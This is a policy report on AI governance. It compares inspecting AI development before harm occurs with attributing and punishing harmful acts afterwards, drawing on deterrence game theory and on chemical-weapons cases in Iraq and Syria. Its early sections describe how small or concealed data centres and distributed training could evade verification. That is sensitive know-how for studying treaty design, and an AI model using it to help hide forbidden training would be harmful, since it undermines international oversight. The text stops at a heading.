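# Attribution and Punishment After the Fact as a Substitute for AI Verification

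## What verification would have to detect, and what attribution offers instead

Governments can govern a dangerous technology through attribution and punishment after the fact. They identify who was responsible for a harmful act and punish them severely enough to deter others, without inspecting anyone's preparations beforehand. Governments have relied on versions of this approach for poison gas, stolen nuclear material and cyberattacks. Most plans for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) would instead have inspectors check what companies and states are building before anyone uses it.

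Verification and attribution start from different evidence. An inspector looking for a hidden training run (the weeks or months of computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produce a leading AI model) has no known event to work from. The inspector has to judge from a list of declared data centres, some satellite images and perhaps electricity records whether another building in the country holds undeclared chips. Finding none does not prove that none exist. An investigator who arrives after an attack on a hospital's computers starts with the damage and works backwards through server logs, malicious code and payment records towards a person. That search can also fail, but everyone agrees that there is someone to find. The investigation also begins too late to protect the patients from the attack.

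Preparation is everything a party does before a harmful use, such as training a model or stockpiling a weapon. Use is the harmful act itself. Ex ante verification is checking, before any harm, that a party is keeping to agreed rules on building or deploying AI. Ex post attribution is establishing, after a harmful act, who carried it out or is responsible for it. Verification is ex ante as long as no harm has occurred, even if a party has already broken a rule, so an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run in its sixth week is still doing ex ante verification.

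*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) borrows its standard for good verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Under that standard, verification should reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", and so deny the violator the benefit. Attribution cannot meet this standard because it identifies the violator only after the violator has benefited. The only option left is to impose a penalty that outweighs the benefit. Threatening that penalty in advance is deterrence by punishment.

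### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the computing a state declares produced the models and outputs the owner says it did, and that those models have the properties the rules require. It also has to rule out undeclared computing, both in known data centres and at unreported sites. The paper proposes six layers of checking, each of which could in principle accomplish both tasks on its own: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. The last three, which rely on people, are close to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The three that rely on hardware will probably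 remain open to circumvention until engineers solve a long list of problems.

Some verification is simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that inspectors with access to a data centre could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras. Remote verification is harder. The delay in a chip's replies to servers around the world limits how far it can be from each server, but anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can send the replies from somewhere else.

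Showing that known chips are not doing forbidden training means accounting for their computing time. A site with *N* chips has *N* × *T* chip-hours to account for over *T* hours. Its owner logs every job, the verifier re-runs a sample of them on hardware that both sides trust, and the hours that pass the check are subtracted from the total. If too few hours remain for a forbidden run, the site has complied. The obstacles are the need for trusted hardware and distributed training, which lets several sites pool their computing. Scher and Thiergart's most practical-sounding remedy is to limit the bandwidth between sites. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and an outside link just wide enough to carry text to users, which is far too narrow for a shared training run.

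Rules on deployment would be harder to verify. A verifier would need to know that the model being tested is the one in service, and many such rules would also require monitoring every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think this monitoring might be feasible if strong security keeps the model's parameters inside a few data centres. Even then, the model must be tested well, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of their work acknowledges that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

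*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most useful overall assessment because it deliberately assumes the worst: that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI on secret material, and that treaties must cover those uses. On those assumptions, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, but not rules on what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues think states could verify such rules after five years of serious effort, and that the prospects for AI-enabled weapons would improve from "very limited" to "limited".

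The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to optimists about verification. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest systems that states built to check nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker earlier systems missed some major violations, and the systems available for AI are at best comparable to those.

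### What would slip through

The hardest part of an inspector's job is finding undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how these become harder to detect as they shrink. It measures their size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of its modest size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment is like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

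One test of this used a program that classifies satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single piece of open research, which included very few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the two also assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If an owner were actively concealing a site, they could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sales records can account for many chips, but not all. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

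The strictest draft treaty in the comparison would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 manages very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a small site with 1,000 of them, which satellite analysts would probably overlook, could exceed that limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Research is harder to police than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Verifiers could still detect some research, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and finding out which ones fail takes enough chips to be visible. Scher also lists 28 ways to check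 limits on research, from code review and resident auditors to sting operations and polygraphs, though some are not ready and some may prove undesirable.

The few published numbers on covert projects come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2026 scenario, *Plan A*, describes a deal between the United States and China. Under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes its estimate that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project running on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project therefore gives a covert project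 less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win.

The last figure combines two conditions, so a slow hidden project would keep it low even if inspectors never found anything. None of these numbers is simply the probability of detection. They also assume a particular idea of winning, and a reader on the group's blog objected that China might sign and cheat just to slow the Americans down.

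These estimates all concern large projects, but much of the harm people fear from AI doesn't require one. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months at a time, so that it leaves smaller activity alone. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing it. Someone who uses such a model to attack a hospital's network operates far below that scale. Inspectors could account for every large data centre in the world and still have no warning of the attack.

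### Why a state may refuse inspection that would work

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments, not seismologists' estimates, about how much doubt to accept and how much spying to tolerate to reduce it. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

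Daley takes the general argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to confirm that a state is complying can also show a rival where it is vulnerable. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work share a building. An AI data centre is a nearly pure example, because the same chips may serve commercial products, ordinary research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. A rival could use the answers to work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and how its best laboratory organises its work.

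Better instruments do not necessarily make verification easier, because inspectors can use the data that reveals a forbidden run to learn other things, and whoever keeps the data can analyse it again in ten years with better tools. The inspected state therefore hands over less, and doubt grows. Domestic opponents of the treaty then demand more certainty, and the demand for access rises again. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the central political obstacle for some of the agreements they studied. Much of the hardware that verification researchers want to build is meant to avoid this trade-off by showing a monitor only whether a state complied. Daley considers it still conjecture that this can work against a hostile state.

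A legal right to inspect may not be enough either. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

Attribution has an advantage here because an investigator can learn a lot from the victim's own machines, with the victim's consent, and the suspect state doesn't have to open its facilities to inspection. Some of the secrecy problem then moves to the accuser, who may have to reveal how it got its evidence.

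### Banning possession and banning use

An older approach in arms control avoids inspection by banning the use of a weapon but not its possession. A ban on possession requires each party to show that it has no hidden stockpile, which again gives inspectors an endless task. Breaking a ban on use, however, is an event that usually has victims and witnesses.

The classic example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It left states free to make and store both, and it set up no inspectorate and no penalties. Many governments joined on the condition that they could use gas in response to a gas attack, so the rule held in good part because states feared retaliation.

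The Protocol's ban on use had mixed success. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other's armies. But Italy, a party to the Protocol, had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 against an opponent that could not reply in kind, and the League of Nations imposed sanctions for the invasion, not for the gas. Governments eventually wanted more than a ban on use. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbade possession and sent inspectors to check, but Syria still used chemical weapons after it joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 falls between the two models because it bans possession but still has no standing system of inspection.

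A use ban for AI might forbid using it to attack a hospital or make a pathogen. People could notice a breach without counting chips. The parallel with gas is imperfect, because gas injuries show which weapon was used, whereas a crippled hospital network may look much the same whether a person or an AI system broke in. Enforcing a rule against using AI to cause harm therefore requires evidence that AI was involved, which a rule against the harm itself would not.

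### The chain a substitute would need

For punishment after the fact to do the work of inspection, five things have to happen.

1. Somebody notices the harm. With a hospital that is immediate. With stolen data, or a flaw that someone has quietly planted in widely used software, it can take months or never happen.
2. Somebody identifies the author. The investigation may produce no name. It may also end in misidentification, which is blaming the wrong party for an act that did occur, perhaps because of a false flag, an act that its author staged so that the evidence points to someone else.
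3. The finding convinces the people whose help the punishment requires, such as allies, judges or a public. How certain a body must be before it states a finding is its standard of proof; "reasonable grounds" is one such standard.
4. Somebody imposes a cost, on a party within reach and able to bear it.
5. Those who might do the same expect all this beforehand. What should weigh with them is the expected penalty, the size of the punishment multiplied by the probability that it reaches the guilty party.

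Each step in the chain adds a chance of failure. If each of the first four steps succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, punishment follows only about 41% of attacks (0.8⁴). Verification also depends on the later steps, because an inspector who finds a secret data centre must still convince other governments, and they must still act. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they stop at detection and do not specify the response or what it would take for that response to deter.

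The strong version of the case for attribution is that it can replace verification, so states can leave preparation unchecked and rely on the fear of punishment. In 1925, governments accepted something close to this for poison gas. None of the verification researchers defends it for AI. Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart all want inspection systems built. Daley objects that a monitoring system yields "information, not a warning" if it reveals a forbidden training run only after the owner has finished and copied the model. An investigation that waits for an attack starts even later.

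The weak claim is that attribution covers what verification misses, such as the container of chips, the downloaded model, or the state that never let inspectors in. Several verification researchers make a similar claim. Mittelsteadt treats deterrence as a second purpose of inspection, worthwhile even where Nitze's standard can't be met. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drops the demand for perfect security because a cheat who must stay hidden has to weigh the odds and consequences of discovery. Scher goes furthest, guessing informally that making the research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, if people believed the law would be enforced. But all three arguments are about punishing forbidden preparation. Someone who breaks no rule until the day of the attack can't be punished before then, and whether the threat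 of a later penalty would restrain that person is a separate question.

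## When the threat of later punishment deters

The expected penalty for a harmful act depends on the probability *a* that investigators correctly attribute the act, the probability *f* that punishment then follows, and the size *P* of the penalty. If the act is worth *B* to whoever commits it, the threat deters when

*a* × *f* × *P* > *B*

Suppose an attacker would gain 100 from an attack and lose 400 if punished. Investigators name the right party 30% of the time (*a*), and half of those findings lead to punishment (*f*). The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 400 = 60, so the attack is still worthwhile even though the penalty is four times the gain. To deter it, the joint probability *a* × *f* would have to rise from 0.15 to more than 100/400, or 0.25. If only one factor changed, investigators would have to identify the attacker more than half the time, governments would have to punish the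 attacker after more than five in six correct findings, or the penalty would have to exceed 667, which only helps if the attacker has that much to lose.

This assumes that the attacker keeps the gain. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) assumes instead that retaliation also cancels the gain, which lowers the required probability to *B*/(*B* + *P*), or 0.2 in this example. That assumption fits stolen money that a court can order the thief to return, but not a stolen weapon design, because the thief keeps the knowledge.

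The condition also leaves out wrongful punishment, which weakens the threat as well as harming the innocent. If attacking brings a 30% chance of punishment but not attacking still brings a 10% chance, attacking adds only 20 percentage points of risk. The added expected penalty is then 0.2 × 400 = 80, which is too small to deter the attack. Without wrongful punishment, it would be 0.3 × 400 = 120, which would be enough.

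### Several suspects and one defender

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) use game theory to model mistakes in attribution, with cyberattacks in mind. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which is all the evidence it has about what happened. The signal might include the location of the servers, the style of the code or the choice of target, or it might show nothing unusual. The defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

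In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker gains from attacking and loses if the defender punishes it. An attack always leaves the defender worse off, but punishing the culprit makes up for part of the damage, perhaps by stopping an attack that is still under way. Punishing an innocent party does the defender more harm than good. The model sets the extra loss from a mistake at 1 and the benefit of punishing at *y*, which is always less than 1. The defender's standard of proof is then 1 − *y*, the probability of guilt above which punishing is worth the risk. If *y* is 0.25, for example, the defender punishes only when it is more than 75% sure.

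The defender can see an attack where there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one, or blame the wrong party. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the hackers were simulating an attack for the party's own Michigan branch. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence when Stuxnet, a computer worm, wrecked their centrifuges. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

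### How one suspect shelters the others

The defender's suspicion of each party depends on the evidence and on how often that party attacks. Suppose the defender knows that either A or B attacked, but the evidence doesn't favour either. In any month, A attacks with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.1. A then gets two thirds of the suspicion (0.2/0.3) and B gets one third. If A doubles its rate to 0.4, B's share falls to one fifth (0.1/0.5).

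Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of the defender punishing a suspect equals that suspect's share of the suspicion. B can carry out an attack worth 100, and the penalty is 400. When B's share was one third, its expected penalty was 133, so it held back. At one fifth, the expected penalty is 80, so B attacks, even though its motives, the penalty and the forensics have not changed.

B's extra attacks then make A somewhat less suspect, so A attacks a little more in turn. Baliga and colleagues prove that this process settles at a single set of attack rates. Suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to one another, so if all of them doubled their rates, none would become less suspect. In economists' models of crime waves, by contrast, more crime overstretches the police, and the same town can settle at either a low or a high level of crime.

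A defender that retaliates mainly against its worst enemies can therefore encourage everyone else to attack. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China first, it would give North Korea and Iran "impunity". Extra attacks by North Korea and Iran would also make Russia and China less suspect. Baliga and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2018 US defence strategy, which focused on Russia and China.

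An extension of the model, in which one attacker can imitate the others, also predicts whom that attacker would impersonate in a false flag operation. Other things being equal, it prefers a party that attacks often or is easy to copy. It also prefers a party whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. That party's real attacks usually leave evidence pointing clearly to it, so the defender finds such evidence convincing and suspects the impostor less. Better tracing of one country's hackers can therefore make that country more attractive to impersonate. A guilty country with a bad reputation is also somewhat protected, because it can plausibly claim that someone framed it.

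The impostor in this extension only wants to avoid punishment. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga describes an impostor with a more dangerous motive, who would stage a hack that looks Chinese in order to start a war between the United States and China. The model leaves this case out, because no attacker in it gains when the defender punishes somebody else. A threat of automatic retaliation gives an attacker who does gain from this a reason to attack.

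### When better forensics backfire

One might expect any improvement in attribution to strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that four kinds reliably do:

- catching attacks that the defender used to miss, provided it names the right author;
- reducing false alarms;
- improving detection in a way that leaves the accuracy of identification unchanged;
- no longer noticing attacks that the defender notices but cannot pin on their author firmly enough to punish.

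*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, in The National Interest, explains the last of these. Attacks of this kind make the evidence about the others less clear, so a defender that never saw them could be surer about the attacks it did see and more willing to punish.

Other improvements can do harm. In one example, the only attacker is North Korea, which gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from being punished. The United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers after three quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there was no attack. It punishes only when it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour), North Korea attacks 25% of the time and the United States punishes it two thirds of the times it sees suspicious traffic.

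American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of all attacks. The United States now always punishes those attacks. But an alarm without the snippet becomes weaker evidence of an attack, since a real attack might well have contained it. The United States now punishes only a third of these alarms, and North Korea attacks 33% of the time. The extra evidence is never misleading, and the Americans use it correctly, but it still leads to more attacks. If each attack does enough damage, the United States would be better off without the evidence.

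Better detection can also backfire if it makes attackers harder to identify. In another example, either Israel or Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which punishes only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, as do some Saudi attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. At this stage, evidence pointing to Israel is 76% reliable, so Iran acts on it. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half.

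Iran then learns to detect the third of Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these attacks look Saudi. At the existing attack rates, a Saudi-looking attack is only 38% likely to be Saudi. Iran stops punishing such attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of the new Saudi attacks look Israeli, which cuts the reliability of Israeli-looking evidence from 76% to 62%. Iran then stops punishing Israeli-looking attacks as well, and both countries attack whenever they can.

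Baliga and colleagues chose these numbers to show that the effects are possible, so the numbers are not evidence of how common the effects are. They also assume that attackers know about the new forensics. A defender that improved its forensics in secret could only gain, but the improvement would not deter anyone until attackers learned of it.

Adding a milder weapon to the defender's options can also weaken deterrence in the model, though adding a more destructive one never does. A defender that is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used the more destructive one, and attackers will expect this. The result doesn't settle whether to threaten harsher retaliation in practice. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some of the dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

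### Deciding on retaliation in advance

In all of these examples the defender decides what to do after the attack, when punishment can no longer prevent it, and this limits deterrence. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a related game with a single attacker. Its working version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), shows that the attack rate never falls to zero when attribution is imperfect. If nobody ever attacked, every alarm would be false, so the defender would have no reason to retaliate and attacking would become safe.

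Their formula shows what keeps attacks going. Suppose the defender's systems raise an alarm after a fraction *d* of attacks, and a fraction *m* of the time when there was none. Correct retaliation brings the defender *r*, and mistaken retaliation costs it *w*. Once the penalty is large enough, and if both sides know the defender's strength, the attack rate is

*mw* / (*dr* + *mw*)

With *d* at 0.9, *m* at 0.1 and mistaken retaliation doing the defender twice as much harm as correct retaliation does good, the attacker strikes 18% of the time. Halving the false alarms lowers this to 10%. The formula does not include the size of the penalty. If the penalty grows, the defender carries it out less often, and the attacker's expected loss stays the same. The simple condition at the start of this section assumes a fixed probability of follow-through, so it can overstate the effect of a harsher penalty.

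A defender can escape this trap if it can bind itself in advance. Baliga and colleagues mention two ways to do so: a published military doctrine, with consequences for commanders who depart from it, and orders that let commanders retaliate without asking civilian leaders. A defender that commits itself can weigh the attacks its policy will prevent as well as the merits of punishing in each case. In the model, every attacker then attacks less often. Under the best policy, the defender punishes more often after some kinds of evidence, but not after all of them.

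Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker that has an opportunity to attack half the time. In half of those cases, it would gain a quarter as much from attacking as it would lose from being punished. In the other half, the gain would equal the loss. The defender may see weak, middling or strong evidence of an attack. Middling evidence appears a third of the time, whether or not there was an attack. Strong evidence appears after half of all attacks, and a sixth of the time when there was no attack.

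Without a commitment, the defender punishes half the time on middling evidence and half the time on strong evidence. The attacker takes every opportunity, so the overall chance of an attack is one half. With a commitment, the defender never punishes on middling evidence but punishes three quarters of the time on strong evidence, and the chance of an attack falls to one quarter. Punishing on middling evidence had deterred nobody, because an innocent party faced the same risk of it. The remaining attacks are worth making despite the full punishment, so this defender cannot deter them. The commitment also requires the defender to punish in some cases where it would rather not, judging by that case alone.

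Unreliable attribution is an argument against threatening retaliation for every apparent attack. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who wrote a book on cyberwar, proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. But the location of a server is weak evidence of who attacked, and as a threat deters real attacks, a growing share of the remaining alarms will be false. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that policymakers want to be "super macho", and advised a severe response when the proof is good and restraint when it isn't. A defender also shouldn't automatically aim its threats at the most aggressive country, because threats achieve most against parties whose attacks are easy to attribute or who are already close to deciding against attacking.

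Commitment is harder for a group of states. Aambø models a coalition that has to vote before it retaliates. Suppose it has four members, each of which votes independently, with a 60% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10% chance after a false alarm. His formulas then give these results:

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
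| 2 of 4 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 48% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 13% | 0.01% |

For the attack worth 100 with a penalty of 400, a coalition that needs unanimity deters nobody, even if it always knows who attacked, while one that needs three votes does deter the attack. Across the cases he simulated, Aambø found that a majority rule usually gave the best balance and that leaving the decision to a single member did worst. He acknowledges that his assumption that members vote independently is unrealistic, because allies share intelligence and influence one another.

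### Claiming to be strong

A defender might also try to deter attacks by advertising its power to retaliate. That power is hard to prove in cyberspace because, according to War on the Rocks, demonstrating a cyber weapon prompts rivals to fix the flaw it exploits. Welburn and colleagues therefore study claims that a defender can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. In their model, the defender is either strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which.

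Complete honesty isn't stable in this game, because if attackers believed whatever the defender claimed, one type of defender would always gain by posing as the other. Typically, the weak would claim to be strong. It can be stable for a strong defender to always claim strength and a weak one to do so only some of the time, in which case the claim carries some information. In one example from the 2019 version, such claims cut the probability of an attack to 71.5%, from 77.2% when claims carry no information.

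In another example, the probability of an attack rises from 26.0% to 72.9%, and the defender is still slightly better off. More frequent attacks mean that fewer of its retaliations hit an innocent party. The claims also steer attacks towards the times when the defender is strong and gains most from retaliating. This result depends on the assumption that retaliation itself benefits the defender, so it is of little use to a hospital that only wants the attacks to stop.

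Costly signals would be more believable, but they don't fully replace a commitment. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses a defender that can burn money to show how much it values what it is defending. In the cases it compares, a defender that can't commit to a signalling policy in advance does worse than one that can, because it will be tempted to send whichever signal suits it at the time.

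### Where the assumptions fail

In these models, attackers calculate well and know how good the defender's forensics are and what the other suspects are likely to do. Real attackers may not. The three teenagers of 1998, for example, probably did not work out an equilibrium strategy. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe. If the true joint probability of attribution and punishment is 30% but an attacker guesses 10%, the attacker expects a penalty of 40 instead of 120, and goes ahead.

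The models also assume a lot of knowledge about payoffs. The defender knows the range and odds of what an attack is worth to each suspect, though perhaps not the exact value, and both sides know how much harm punishment would do. Some attackers have little that a defender can hit. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who helped build an earlier model of blame in cyber conflict, told R&D World that a victim shouldn't always blame and retaliate publicly, because the attacker may not be vulnerable. In Baliga and colleagues' model, by contrast, punishing a known culprit is always worthwhile, so the model mostly leaves out the failures of political will that make up *f* in the simple condition.

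The defender also has a complete list of suspects. Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that this is true of the models by Baliga and colleagues, Welburn and colleagues, and Axelrod. If a third attacker, C, unknown to the defender, also strikes with probability 0.1, A's true share in the earlier example is one half, but the defender will still put it at two thirds. It will punish A too readily, and C will have nothing to fear. Nobody could list everyone able to misuse an open-weight AI model.

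These models also leave out retaliation by the punished party. Baliga and colleagues suggest a fuller model in which each party can both attack and retaliate. A wrongly punished country might then strike the defender, and the conflict could spread. But if that country couldn't tell who had hit it, it might do nothing, so poor attribution could sometimes stop an escalation.

Finally, the defender always survives. An attack does it a fixed amount of harm and leaves it as able to punish as before. But some attackers, if they succeeded, would leave nobody able to punish them. The probability of follow-through would then be zero, so a larger penalty would not help.

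## Chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria

In the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, United Nations specialists identified a poison gas within a week of an attack. The Security Council then took two years to name Iraq as the user, and Iraq kept using gas until the last months of the war.

### Iraq

Iran first complained to the UN about Iraqi chemical weapons in November 1983. Over Iraq's objections, the Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran the following March. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) describes their six days there. On 14 March they reached a stretch of desert that the Iranians said Iraqi aircraft had bombed the day before. While the specialists watched, volunteers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards removed the fuse from an unexploded bomb and drew off a dark brown, oily liquid. By 19 March, laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland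 had independently identified it as mustard gas. A sample from another attack proved to be tabun, a nerve agent. Its origin was less certain, because a Guard had collected it and the specialists never saw the bomb.

The Secretary-General had asked only whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, what kind and how widely. The specialists therefore did not say who had dropped the bombs. The Security Council met for ten minutes on 30 March 1984. According to the record of its *2524th Meeting* (1984), the members strongly condemned the use of chemical weapons and called on "the States concerned" to respect the Geneva Protocol, but did not name a culprit.

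In April 1985 a UN doctor examined Iranian soldiers in European hospitals and confirmed further use of mustard gas. The UN Security Council said it was appalled but again did not name Iraq. Specialists returned to Iran in early 1986 and this time concluded that Iraqi forces were responsible. The Council first named "Iraqi forces" in its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986), dated 21 March, exactly two years after the first specialists signed their report.

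The attacks continued. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations quotes the later UN missions at length in *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2002). Iran was a party to the dispute, but the quotations come from UN documents. In 1987 the specialists found many civilians among the injured, and in July 1988 they reported that chemical weapons were being used more intensely and more often. Two months before the 1988 report, the Council had passed a resolution saying it expected "both sides" to refrain from using them.

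The worst attack came in March 1988, when gas killed thousands of people in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just captured. The UN sent a single doctor, who could examine patients but not establish who had attacked them. American officials blamed Iran. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* quotes the US Defense Intelligence Agency's reasoning that cyanogen chloride had reportedly caused most of the casualties, that Iraq had never used it, and that Iran had shown interest in it. The agency had wrongly inferred from an unconfirmed report about the gas that Iran was the attacker, and The Trench says some people still believe this.

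The Council never imposed sanctions on Iraq for using gas, and several of its members were supporting Iraq in the war. By 1986 correct attribution was nearly certain, but punishment was so unlikely that the expected penalty was close to zero. Courts eventually punished two individuals. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq ingredients for mustard gas. In 2010 Iraq hanged Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed the campaign against the Kurds. Both men had been safe in Iraq until the US-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003.

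### Syria before 2018

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The attack killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). UN inspectors were already in Damascus investigating earlier allegations, and within four weeks they confirmed that sarin had been used. Like the specialists of 1984, they had no mandate to say who was responsible.

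The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Under a US-Russian deal, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared its stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, supervised their removal. By mid-2014, ships had taken about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country. The threat of punishment had led Syria to disarm, but carrying out the disarmament required inspectors.

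The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and it gained free access only after Assad fled in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that former weapons experts confirmed his government had hidden part of the programme, and that inspectors had visited eight undeclared suspected sites by March 2026. In June a UN official told the Security Council that inspectors had found a cache including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria has since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

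Even a complete declaration would not have stopped the chlorine attacks. The treaty forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but states may keep it for purposes such as purifying water. Inspectors therefore had no grounds for removing it, and after April 2014 government helicopters repeatedly dropped it on rebel-held towns. Finding out who had used it was the only available check.

In August 2015 the Security Council set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. Russia, Assad's ally, rejected the findings against the government. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the chlorine findings, and that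 autumn Russia vetoed every attempt to extend the investigators' mandate. The investigation closed in November.

### The OPCW starts naming perpetrators

No state has a veto at the conference of the treaty's members, and in June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. The team may investigate an attack only if a separate OPCW fact-finding mission has concluded that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and only if the joint investigation had not reported on it. The team applies a standard of "reasonable grounds" and cannot convict anyone or rule that a state has broken the treaty.

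The team has published five reports on seven attacks:

| Published | Attack | Weapon | Party blamed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin (two), chlorine (one) | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |
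| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | 8 years 5 months |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 9 years 3 months |

UN and OPCW investigators have attributed ten chemical attacks to the Syrian government, including the joint investigation's four. The OPCW (2024) concluded that only Islamic State had the means, motive and capability to fire the mustard shells at Marea, which is some evidence against the charge that investigators always blamed Assad.

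### Tracing the cylinder at Kafr Zeita

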